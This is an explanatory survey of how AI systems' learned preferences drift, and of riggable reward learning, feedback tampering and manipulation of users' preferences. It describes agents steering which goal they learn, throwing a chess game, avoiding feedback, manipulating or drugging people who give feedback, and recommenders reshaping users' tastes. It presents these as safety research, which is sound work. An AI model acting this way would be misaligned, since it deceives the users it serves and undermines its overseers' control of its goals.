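# Drift and instability in AI agents' learned preferences, and what they do to preference-based evaluation

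## What learned preferences are and how they can change

A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another. Researchers infer preferences from choices or statements, and the term doesn't imply anything about feelings. AI systems acquire preferences in training, and some continue to acquire them in use from new information and experience. People measure these preferences to train models, rank them and predict their behavior. But preferences often change after they are measured, and a measurement is useful for these purposes only if the preference is still much the same when someone relies on it.

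### Two senses of "learned preference"

A learned preference can be a system's estimate of what a person wants. A model trained on thousands of human judgments about which of two answers is better holds such an estimate, as does a program that infers someone's aims from their actions, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. The term can also mean a pattern in the system's own choices. If a language model answers the same either-or question many times and tends to pick one option, that tendency is a preference, whatever its cause.

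A system may estimate correctly what its user wants and still choose differently when the choice is its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of described outcomes and reported that the larger models' choices fitted coherent utilities. The researchers also warn against conflating a model's own values with the scores that developers train on human feedback. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) add in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that describing a model as having preferences means only that it behaves as if some ordering produced its choices, and implies nothing about the mechanism inside.

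An estimate of what a person wants can go out of date when the person's wants change, even if the system doesn't. A pattern in the system's choices doesn't estimate anything outside the system, so it changes only when the system's behavior does.

### Utilities, rewards and training on comparisons

A utility is a number assigned to an option, with higher numbers for options chosen more often. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes for a learning agent, which tries to maximize its score. In older applications an engineer wrote the rule, for example to penalize a machine for each unit of energy it used. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the mathematics of such agents assumes a fixed score for a given action in a given situation, whereas human preferences drift with experience. They can shift even within one sitting, as a labeler works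 through many examples that the training procedure treats as independent.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback derives its reward function from people's comparisons. The developer starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. People then see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these marks to score preferred answers higher. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, since it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Lambert describes the method as one component of a longer process, alongside imitation and training on tasks with checkable answers. Both kinds of learned preference exist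 after training. The reward model contains an estimate of what the labelers liked, and the language model has choice patterns that the training has shaped but may not fully determine.

### From choices to numbers

The usual way to turn choices into utilities is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, relates, Ernst Zermelo had found it in 1929 while studying chess. It reads

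$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that the chooser picks option A when offered A and B, $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the utilities of the two options, and $e$ is the constant 2.718. Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = u_A-u_B$$

where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. To fit the model, a computer searches for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. Reward models usually rest on the same formula, with the score of an answer in the place of $u$.

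Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. Only the differences between scores matter, so comparisons alone cannot fix a zero point. The noise in the choices sets the unit of the scale. If two choosers rank the options the same way, the more consistent one gets wider gaps between scores. The gap between A and B therefore measures how reliably A is chosen over B, but not necessarily how much better A is in any other sense.

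The Thurstonian model is older. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927, started from the fact that one observer judging the same pair on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He inferred that the impression an item makes must fluctuate. In the form that Mazeika and colleagues use, the utility of each option varies along a bell curve, and

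$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average utilities of the two options, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of their utilities (how widely each fluctuates), and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If all the variances are equal, the two models give very similar results in practice, according to Bradley. With separate variances the Thurstonian model can also represent an option that the chooser judges erratically.

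Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after every comparison. The winner gains points and the loser loses the same number. That number is larger when the result is more surprising, and it is scaled by a fixed multiplier that the system's designer chooses. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) note in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* that each update moves the two ratings towards a better Bradley–Terry fit to the latest result. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance of winning.

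Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models are both random utility models. In both, each choice compares the options' fixed utilities plus independent random noise, and only the noise is assumed to vary.

### Four sources of change

Two measurements of a preference may disagree only because of random noise. Each answer has an element of chance, unrelated to the setting, the date or the previous answer. People are noisy too. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. More than a thousand of the prompts were bare greetings, and voters declared a winner 79% of the time even though many of the models' replies barely differed. Extra trials average out this kind of variation.

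A model's preferences can be unstable across settings, meaning that its answer depends on the wording, the order of the options or the task around the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the same choices, sometimes on their own and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Changing the task affected the answers far more than paraphrasing did. More trials of the standalone question would have given a more precise estimate for that question only.

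Drift is a change of preference over time, through experience, accumulated text or further training. It is easy to overestimate. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items day after day in the weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections, and defined drift as the average absolute difference between a model's scores on two days. For presidential actions, this difference was 0.46 to 0.62 points after 25 days for Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus. But a model whose disposition never changed would also show a difference, because its answers vary from run to run. Better evidence of drift is how much the difference grows as the days between scores increase. It was only 0.06 to 0.14 points larger after 25 days than after one.

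Drift is also easy to miss. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one model's moral judgments in June and August and found that one component of the model's bias had halved while a related one had stayed exactly the same. A single summary score could have hidden this change. The model's version was the same in both months, but customers do not control the software through which a company serves a model, so the paper recommends recording the date of every measurement along with the model's name.

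The remaining source is ordinary learning from evidence. An agent that cares about outcomes will value an option by what it expects to follow:

$$V(A) = \sum_o p(o \mid A)\,u(o)$$

where $V(A)$ is the value of choosing A, the sum runs over the possible outcomes $o$, $p(o \mid A)$ is the probability the agent gives to outcome $o$ if it chooses A, and $u(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. New evidence changes the probabilities. The agent may then switch from A to B although every $u(o)$ is what it was, and a good agent should. This is harmless as long as the agent cannot steer what it learns; a learning process is riggable if the learner's own actions can shift its expected result.

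### One percentage, several explanations

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B 200 times and picks A 140 times (70%). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a log-odds gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. At least three different kinds of agent could have produced that record.

| What lies behind the 70% | Log-odds gap | Chance of A on the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| Steady noise | 0.85 throughout | 70% |
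| 95% in one setting and 45% in another, with 100 trials in each | 2.94 in one, −0.20 in the other | 95% or 45%, depending on the setting |
| 90% in the first 100 trials, 50% in the last 100 | 2.20 early, 0 late | About 50%, or less if the decline is continuing |

With steady noise, 70% is the best forecast there is, and knowing the agent's previous choice does not improve it.

For the agent with two settings, 70% is the right forecast for choosing A only if the forecaster doesn't know which setting comes next and expects both equally often. Anyone about to use the agent only in the second setting should expect it to choose B slightly more often than A, so the overall verdict that it prefers A is wrong for that use. If the setting is hidden but lasts for a while, the agent's last choice helps predict its next one. Within the same setting, the chance that it chooses A next is 79% after one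 A and 49% after one B. In an untested third setting, the agent could choose A at any rate.

Bradley's review contains a real case of this kind involving people. Two judges compared pork roasts from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair. The first judge chose the diet 1 roast in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven. The pooled data show no significant preference among the diets, but a separate test finds that chance would produce a disagreement this large between the judges less than 2% of the time. A single language model may also behave like several judges with different preferences. Chawla and colleagues asked seven openly available models the same questions repeatedly, and in many cases a mixture of several orderings predicted the choices better than one noisy ordering did. In such a model, the "setting" could switch without any visible change in the question.

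For the agent whose preference has faded, the early trials no longer reflect its current preference. A Bradley–Terry model fit to all 200 trials gives a gap of 0.85 regardless of their order, because the model assumes that the preference stays constant. Elo gives recent results more weight and would end up near a gap of zero, provided its update steps are large enough that the first half of the trials has little remaining effect on the ratings.

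Comparing the first and second halves of the record can distinguish drift from instability, given enough trials. With 100 trials in each half, a fall from 90% to 50% is about six times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. With ten in each half, it is only about twice the standard error, and a smaller shift would be hard to distinguish from chance. If all the trials in one setting come before all those in the other, the tester can't tell instability from drift however the data are analyzed, so the settings should be mixed throughout the test.

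Learning from evidence could produce the same fall from 90% to 50%. Suppose A and B are suppliers, and the agent has seen A deliver late several times. It may now choose A less often while still liking punctual delivery as much as before. One check is to offer it a choice between an on-time delivery and a late one, without naming the suppliers. If it prefers the on-time delivery as strongly as before, it has probably revised its beliefs about A. Another check is to put the original question to a fresh copy that has not seen the late deliveries. A return to 90% shows that seeing them caused the change, but not whether they served as evidence or changed what the agent wants. An agent that has only learned about A should also return to it once A delivers on time again, whereas an agent that has stopped caring about punctuality would have no such reason to return.

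### What people use the measurements for

Preference-based evaluation means judging a system by the choices that people, model judges or the system itself make between options. Its most familiar use is to rank models. Arena, for example, turns its visitors' votes into a leaderboard. Jung and colleagues examined 135,634 of these judgments on 53 models, from April to July 2025. Programming and AI topics made up about 30% of the prompts, and the ranking varied with the type of prompt. A leaderboard can therefore change when visitors start asking different things, even if the models stay the same.

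Auditors can study a model's values by having it make choices. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o and calculated that it treated one life in Japan as worth roughly ten in the United States. An auditor wants to know whether such an exchange rate would hold when the model is doing real work. Trhlik and colleagues tested five other models and found that changing the task shifted these exchange rates by a median factor of about 2.5.

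The third use is to assess a model's welfare. The idea is that if anything can go well or badly for a model, its choices may be evidence of what does. Here too, the setting affects the choices. Trhlik and colleagues cite a report from the AI company Anthropic on one of its models, whose preferences in a welfare test shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. Someone who wanted to act on those preferences for the model's sake would first have to decide which answers to follow.

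## Checking whether an agent can steer what it learns to want

An agent that learns its goal from people often has to act before it has finished learning. The blog post *Rigged reward learning* describes a domestic robot whose owner sets a switch to either "tidy" or "cook". If cooking brings more reward, the robot can gain by setting the switch to "cook" itself or by manipulating the owner into doing so. Either way, it adopts the goal on the switch, just as it would if the owner had chosen freely. To distinguish these cases from a free choice, we need a definition of learning that excludes steering.

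*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proposes two such definitions, one stricter than the other. Developers usually train a reward function first and then train an agent to maximize it. The definitions are for an agent that learns the reward function while maximizing it, and can therefore influence the feedback it learns from to its own advantage.

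### What counts as a learning process

On each of $n$ turns, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$. Its history is the full record $h_n = a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots a_no_n$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. An environment $\mu$ determines how likely each observation is, and the prior $\xi$ is the agent's initial belief about which environment it is in. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every complete history. A learning process $\rho$ assigns each reward function a probability $P(R \mid h_n,\rho)$ given the history.

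Very little is ruled out so far. A robot that writes down a goal and then adopts whatever it has written has a learning process in this sense. The trouble comes from what the agent maximizes, which is the expected score under the reward function it ends up with:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R(h_n)$$

The agent's actions affect this value by changing both the outcomes and the $R$ used to score them. The agent can therefore raise the value by doing better at its goal or by acquiring an easier one.

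The stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. This means that the environment alone settles which reward function is right, or how probable each one is, and the agent's history only helps it work out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ from environments to reward functions such that, for every history,

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

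where $P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$ is the agent's belief about its environment after seeing $h_n$.

The weaker condition, unriggability, concerns only averages. Reward functions can be averaged like numbers: half of one plus half of another is again a reward function. Let $e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$ be the average that the agent holds at the end. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$, the expected final average

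$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In an uninfluenceable process, the final average depends only on the agent's final beliefs about its environment. Whatever the agent does, those final beliefs, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its present beliefs, so its policy can't change the expected final average.

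### A child asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and permanently adopts the answer. This rule stays the same throughout, and only the child's beliefs about the parents vary. The banker reward function $R_B$ gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function $R_D$ gives a reward of 1, whichever parent the child asks.

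Suppose the child believes that its parents agree and are equally likely to favor banking or medicine. Their shared preference is then a fact that the child can discover by asking either parent. The process is uninfluenceable, with $\eta$ assigning $R_B$ to the world where both say banker and $R_D$ to the world where both say doctor. The child expects a reward of 5.5 whichever parent it asks.

Now suppose the parents' answers are independent, each equally likely to be banker or doctor. The expected reward function is $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is influenceable. In one of the four possible worlds, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. A child who asks the mother there becomes certain of $R_B$, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of $R_D$, so $\eta$ would have to give both reward functions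 probability 1 in the same world, which is impossible. The child's choice of parent decides its career in that world, although the child cannot know in advance which parent leads to which career.

If the child is sure that its mother will say banker and its father will say doctor, the expected reward function is $R_B$ after asking her and $R_D$ after asking him. The child learns nothing from either answer, but it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. It asks its mother because it can earn a reward of 10 under $R_B$ and only 1 under $R_D$.

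The rule was the same in all three cases, so nobody can certify a rule such as "do what your parent says" without considering what the agent already knows.

### Comparing policies to detect steering

Under an unriggable process the expected reward function is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Because the expected final average is the same for every policy, it has a single well-defined value $e_\rho(h_m)$ at each point along the way. Taking action $a$ and observing $o$ moves it to $e_\rho(h_mao)$. Averaged over the possible observations, these new values must give back the old one:

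$$e_\rho(h_m)=\sum_o P(o\mid h_ma,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_mao)\quad\text{for every action }a$$

A single observation may move the agent's estimate of its goal a long way, but the agent should not be able to choose an action that moves the estimate in a direction known beforehand. If it can predict from its own policy how its goal will change, it is steering.

Armstrong gives an example in *Learning and manipulating learning*, a summary of the paper. A coin has landed out of sight, and the side it shows determines which of two reward functions is right. An agent that looks will become certain of one or the other, with equal probability, while an agent that doesn't look stays evenly divided between them. The agent's average belief is the same in both cases, and looking affects only the spread around it. If the agent can also turn the coin to heads, it can make the heads reward function certain, and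 the averages are no longer equal.

The martingale is the expected reward *function*, but the amount of reward the agent expects to earn may well depend on its policy, since a competent agent earns more than a clumsy one under any fixed goal.

To detect steering, a tester has to compare where different policies would lead from the same starting point, because one agent's estimate can show no trend over time even when the agent is steering. The child who is sure of both answers and has already decided to ask its mother expects $R_B$ from the start, so its forecast never moves and the record looks like well-calibrated learning.

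The comparison also has to cover many environments, in the proportions the agent expects. If the hidden coin shows heads, copies of the agent that look will all adopt the heads reward function and copies that don't will stay undecided. This difference is ordinary learning, and it cancels out only over many coins, half of which land tails. Suppose a tester sends 100 copies of an agent to one adviser and 100 to another, each in a freshly drawn environment, and 50 of the first group but only 20 of the second adopt the banker reward function. The gap of 30 percentage points is more than four times its standard error, so the choice of adviser very probably shifts the goal.

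### An unriggable agent that plays to lose

An agent can pass this test and still reverse its goal. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its reward function gives 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it gets its reward if its opponent wins. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent does best by making the swap.

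The process is still unriggable, because before the toss the agent has a one-half chance of ending up rewarded for a white win, with or without the swap. The swap changes which reward function goes with which result of the toss, but this doesn't show up in the average.

Comparing different policies in the same environment reveals the influence. If the coin lands heads, an agent that left things alone is certain that white should win, while an agent that made the swap is certain that black should. When two policies in the same environment lead to certainty about different reward functions, the learning process is influenceable, by the same contradiction as with the disagreeing parents.

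Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same probabilities for all observations and the same expected reward function after every complete history. The two processes therefore have the same optimal policies. For the child with independent parents, the equivalent rule is:

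| World | Reward function assigned to it |
|---|---|
| Both parents would say banker | $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ |
| Both would say doctor | $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ |
| They would disagree | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ |

A child who hears "banker" from its mother knows that the father would be equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first and last rows is exactly $R_B$, as it should be.

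The chess player's uninfluenceable equivalent has the same optimal policy, which is to make the swap and lose, so the theorem doesn't make the chess player harmless. Constructing that equivalent requires adding environments where the coin's outcome depends on whether the agent made the swap. Armstrong acknowledges in his summary that the larger set may need to include "impossible" environments.

There is also a practical reason to prefer the stricter condition. Armstrong's 2021 post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that the process with independent parents is unriggable only because the two ways of disagreeing happen to be equally likely. New information can change those odds. If the child learns that its father has only a 20% chance of saying banker, asking him leads to $R_B$ a fifth of the time, while asking the mother still leads to it half the time, so the process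 becomes riggable. The post contrasts this with a case where a single source, imagined as a ghost, determines both parents' answers. If the child finds the ghost's diary, its forecast shifts equally for both parents, so it still gains nothing by choosing between them.

An AI can learn the wrong thing even from an uninfluenceable process. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI must find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. If it immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer, the process meets both conditions, but the answer is wrong half the time. A more careful procedure, in which the AI first identifies the honest guard and asks only that one, is riggable. An AI that expects an inconvenient answer could avoid ever becoming sure who is honest, or take control of the honest guard.

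### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable agent may do something that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Take the child who knows that its mother will say banker and its father doctor, and add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function turns out to apply. The payoffs are then:

| | Scored by $R_B$ | Scored by $R_D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
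| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns, but the child asks its mother because it compares the 9 it will get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

An agent that acts optimally under an unriggable process provably never sacrifices reward with certainty. Under a riggable process, whether it does depends on the rewards at stake. But for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabeled, without changing the structure of the learning, so that the optimal policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. If an agent otherwise plans well, such a choice is strong evidence of rigging, because no goal under consideration can explain it.

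### Learning what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process, which they explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. Under the remedy, the instruction refers to what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

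To apply this generally, the designer picks a default policy $\bar\pi$ and defines the right reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following it:

$$P(R\mid\eta_{\bar\pi},\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\bar\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$$

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

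Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy in a four-by-three grid, with the same parents and careers. The agent can collect money, worth 10 under $R_B$, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under $R_D$, and each step costs 0.1. The father stands one square from the agent, and the mother stands two squares away in the other direction. The first parent the agent reaches determines its reward function, which until then is an even mix of $R_B$ and $R_D$. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats whatever career she would name as the right one. The researchers trained both agents 1,000 times in each setup by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The table shows what the learned behavior is worth when the mother's answer counts as correct.

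| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent's behavior | Standard agent's reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Avoids both and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, on either career | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

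In the first row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip because its learning process moves to $R_B$ only after the mother has spoken, even if the agent already knows what she would say. In the second row, the agent refuses to learn. By staying away from its parents, it keeps the even mix, under which the money seems to be worth 5, and it values its plan at 4.9. When the answers are independent, the standard agent again overrates its plan, at 5.2, because it treats the father's answer as final even when the mother would have disagreed.

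These results assume a particular default policy. If the default had been to visit the father, his answer would have been the correct one, and the scores would have been different. The experiment shows the loss from steering once someone has decided whose answer counts, but it doesn't show how to make that decision.

The agent must also be able to work out what the default policy would have led to. This was easy in the grid, but Everitt and Hutter note that in general the feedback has to come from stable causes that work the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds. An agent built like this may also ignore a genuine correction if the person would not have made it under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues accept a similar drawback. They expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so designers have to get much of an uninfluenceable process right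 in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show that the remedy is a special case of a broader method. The designer chooses a part of the environment, such as a user's tastes, that the agent should not use as a means to an end. Training then scores each action as if that part had developed the way it would under some default behavior. In a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article, this slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to steer therefore makes a system safe only if its unintended side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues add that, beyond a single time step,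 experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method relies on, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

### Feedback tampering

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, had studied the same problem under another name. They call it reward gaming when an agent exploits a mistake in how its reward is computed, and reward tampering when it changes the computation. In feedback tampering, a kind of reward tampering, the agent interferes with the feedback that trains its reward function. It might prevent the user from giving feedback, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting the user.

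Their method is to draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it affects. If a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through the feedback to the reward, the agent may have an incentive to tamper. A chain that reaches the reward only through the agent's later actions is less worrying, because the agent can use the feedback only as information.

Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as similar to such an incentive. In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong matches the two frameworks piece by piece. Everitt and Hutter treat the user's true reward function as a separate variable, and they divide observations into states, which the reward function scores, and data, which inform the agent about the reward function. Armstrong's framework makes the true reward function part of the environment. The two approaches can still give different results.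 Arrows in a diagram show where influence is possible, whatever the probabilities, so a diagram would flag the chess player's swap, while the martingale test does not because it depends on the probabilities.

One of the three remedies Everitt and Hutter consider is for the agent to evaluate all its plans by its current reward function and to plan as if that function will never change. The agent then gains nothing by altering later feedback, but it also has no reason to keep the feedback channel open.

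Another remedy is to treat feedback as evidence about a fixed reward function that belongs to the user. This agent does have a reason to protect the feedback channel, but it needs a correct model of how likely each piece of feedback is, given what the user wants and who is speaking. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that can consult an expert or a fool. With a correct model, the agent learns from the expert and disregards the fool, but if the model gives both the same credibility, it may consult both and average their answers. The agent never observes the user's true reward function, so data alone cannot correct the model, and the designer has to specify it. The remaining remedy, the counterfactual one, avoids that difficulty but needs a safe default policy, which Everitt and Hutter suggest training in an isolated simulation to a modest level of skill.

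Neither of the last two remedies removes the agent's incentive to get more information. This incentive is usually welcome, but Everitt and Hutter point out that it could lead an agent to interrogate a user by force.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes having the user rate an action other than the one the agent has just taken. If the agent's action corrupts the rating, the undeserved approval goes to the other action, so training doesn't reinforce the corruption. In a 3D environment, agents trained this way performed well without tampering, though they needed a lot of feedback. The proof assumes that corruption shifts the ratings of all actions by the same amount. Flattery that made a user fonder of one option would violate that assumption.

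Gaming is harder to distinguish from tampering when the feedback comes from a person's judgment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes the behavior it found as "feedback gaming". It argues that the models exploited flaws in how users gave feedback, and that "tampering" better fits deeper and more lasting changes to what users value. It also says that either term is consistent with the mathematics.

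### What the definitions leave out

A reader's comment under Armstrong's summary raises the most serious objection. Suppose the learning process always assigns the same reward function, which counts how often the human teacher smiles. The agent cannot change this assignment, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The reader concludes that the property does not provide what its name implies, and recommends models that represent the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment. The example is sound, but the definitions still work as tests of learning, because the agent is pursuing a bad reward function that it did not steer the process toward. A designer who wants to protect the teacher has to check the reward function as well as the process that produced it.

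Another exchange concerned whether careful Bayesian agents need the test at all. Rohin Shah argued that an agent with a fixed prior over the person's reward function, acting optimally on it, has no reason to rig its learning relative to that prior. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong agrees, provided that the prior and the updates concern things the agent truly cannot affect. But a learning process can consist of a prior and updates and still be riggable. An agent might start out thinking it equally likely that it should value cake or death and update on whatever its programmer says, but it could then influence what the programmer says. Armstrong adds that preferences are not plain facts about the world, so somebody has to supply the assumptions that connect what people do with what they want. Without such assumptions, an agent that orders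 its user's dinner can observe every meal and still be unable to infer what the user likes.

Armstrong and colleagues ask whether the agent can affect its conclusion about the right reward function, not whether it can change the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses the same word, "uninfluenceable", for the second question: a person's reward function is uninfluenceable if it would develop the same way under every policy as it would if the system did nothing. A recommender whose users come to like what it shows them fails this condition, even if its estimate of their tastes is always accurate.

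## Learning from people whose preferences change

A system that learns what someone wants usually fits one reward function to the person's feedback and maximizes it as if the person's preferences were fixed. If those preferences later change, the system keeps pursuing the old ones. A system whose actions can change the person's preferences may also raise its score by making the person easier to satisfy, even if its learning process is not riggable, meaning that its actions cannot bias which reward function it learns.

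*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it for fast food. If the assistant follows her first instruction, it overrides what she wants now. But an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that makes her easier to please. She would then be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

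### A decision process with changing rewards

The standard model of a learning agent is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action, and a single reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, which has five parts:

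- $S$, the possible states of the outside world
- $\Theta$, the possible cognitive states of the person
- $A$, the actions open to the system
- $T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$, the probability that action $a$ moves the world from $s$ to $s'$ and the person from $\theta$ to $\theta'$
- $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, a reward function for each cognitive state $\theta$

A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how they evaluate an action, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a change in belief or hunger as a change in reward function, but they doubt that current methods of learning from feedback can distinguish such changes from changes in preferences.

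Each reward function can score every step, including steps the person experienced in a different cognitive state. If no policy is best under every reward function, the designer has to decide which functions count.

### A three-step example

Suppose a music service has three steps to please a listener. Each step spent serving the listener's present taste scores 10. The service can instead spend the first step changing that taste, which scores 0. Each of the two remaining steps then scores 18 if judged by the changed taste and 0 if judged by the original one.

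| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total by the current taste | Total by the original taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the present taste | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Change the taste | 0 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 0 |

The three middle columns use the listener's taste at that step. On this measure, changing the taste scores 36 and leaving it alone scores 30, but by the original taste the scores are 0 and 30. The listener and the service are the same in both calculations, so whether training rewards the influence depends entirely on which taste is used for scoring.

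The better choice also depends on the length of the plan. Over two steps, serving the present taste scores higher, 20 to 18, even when each step is judged by the taste held at the time, but over ten steps changing the taste scores higher, 162 to 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible reward functions and a predictable, irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximizes current satisfaction will have an incentive to cause the change once it plans far enough ahead.

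Short planning horizons aren't safe either. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, which gets more clicks right away but leaves users disillusioned. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

The total of 36 also assumes that both tastes are measured in the same unit. More consistent choices widen the gaps on a fitted scale, so a listener who merely became more decisive would seem to get more out of each song. If the 18 were really worth 9 on the original scale, changing the taste would earn only 18 in total and would lose. Asking each self how strongly it feels may not help, because each could exaggerate to outvote the other.

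### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation counts. The table applies them to the listener. It assumes that the listener's taste would stay the same without interference, that ordinary service is the default, and that the listener would also rate the first step 0 after the change in taste.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Does it favor changing the taste? | Main fault |
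|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Yes, 36 to 30 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes, 36 to 30 | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No, 0 to 30 | Locks in the starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | No, 0 to 30 | Gives up on helping people improve on that development |
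| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with influence forbidden | No | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | No, 0 to 10 | Favors clickbait and plans poorly |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Someone has to know which state is right |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | No | Often permits only inaction |

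Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to maximizing real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. In one example, showing conspiracy theories to a user named Bob scores −100 while he dislikes them and 100 per step once he believes them. Leaving him alone scores 10 per step. Over three steps, converting him scores 100 in total (−100 + 100 + 100), compared with 30 for leaving him alone.

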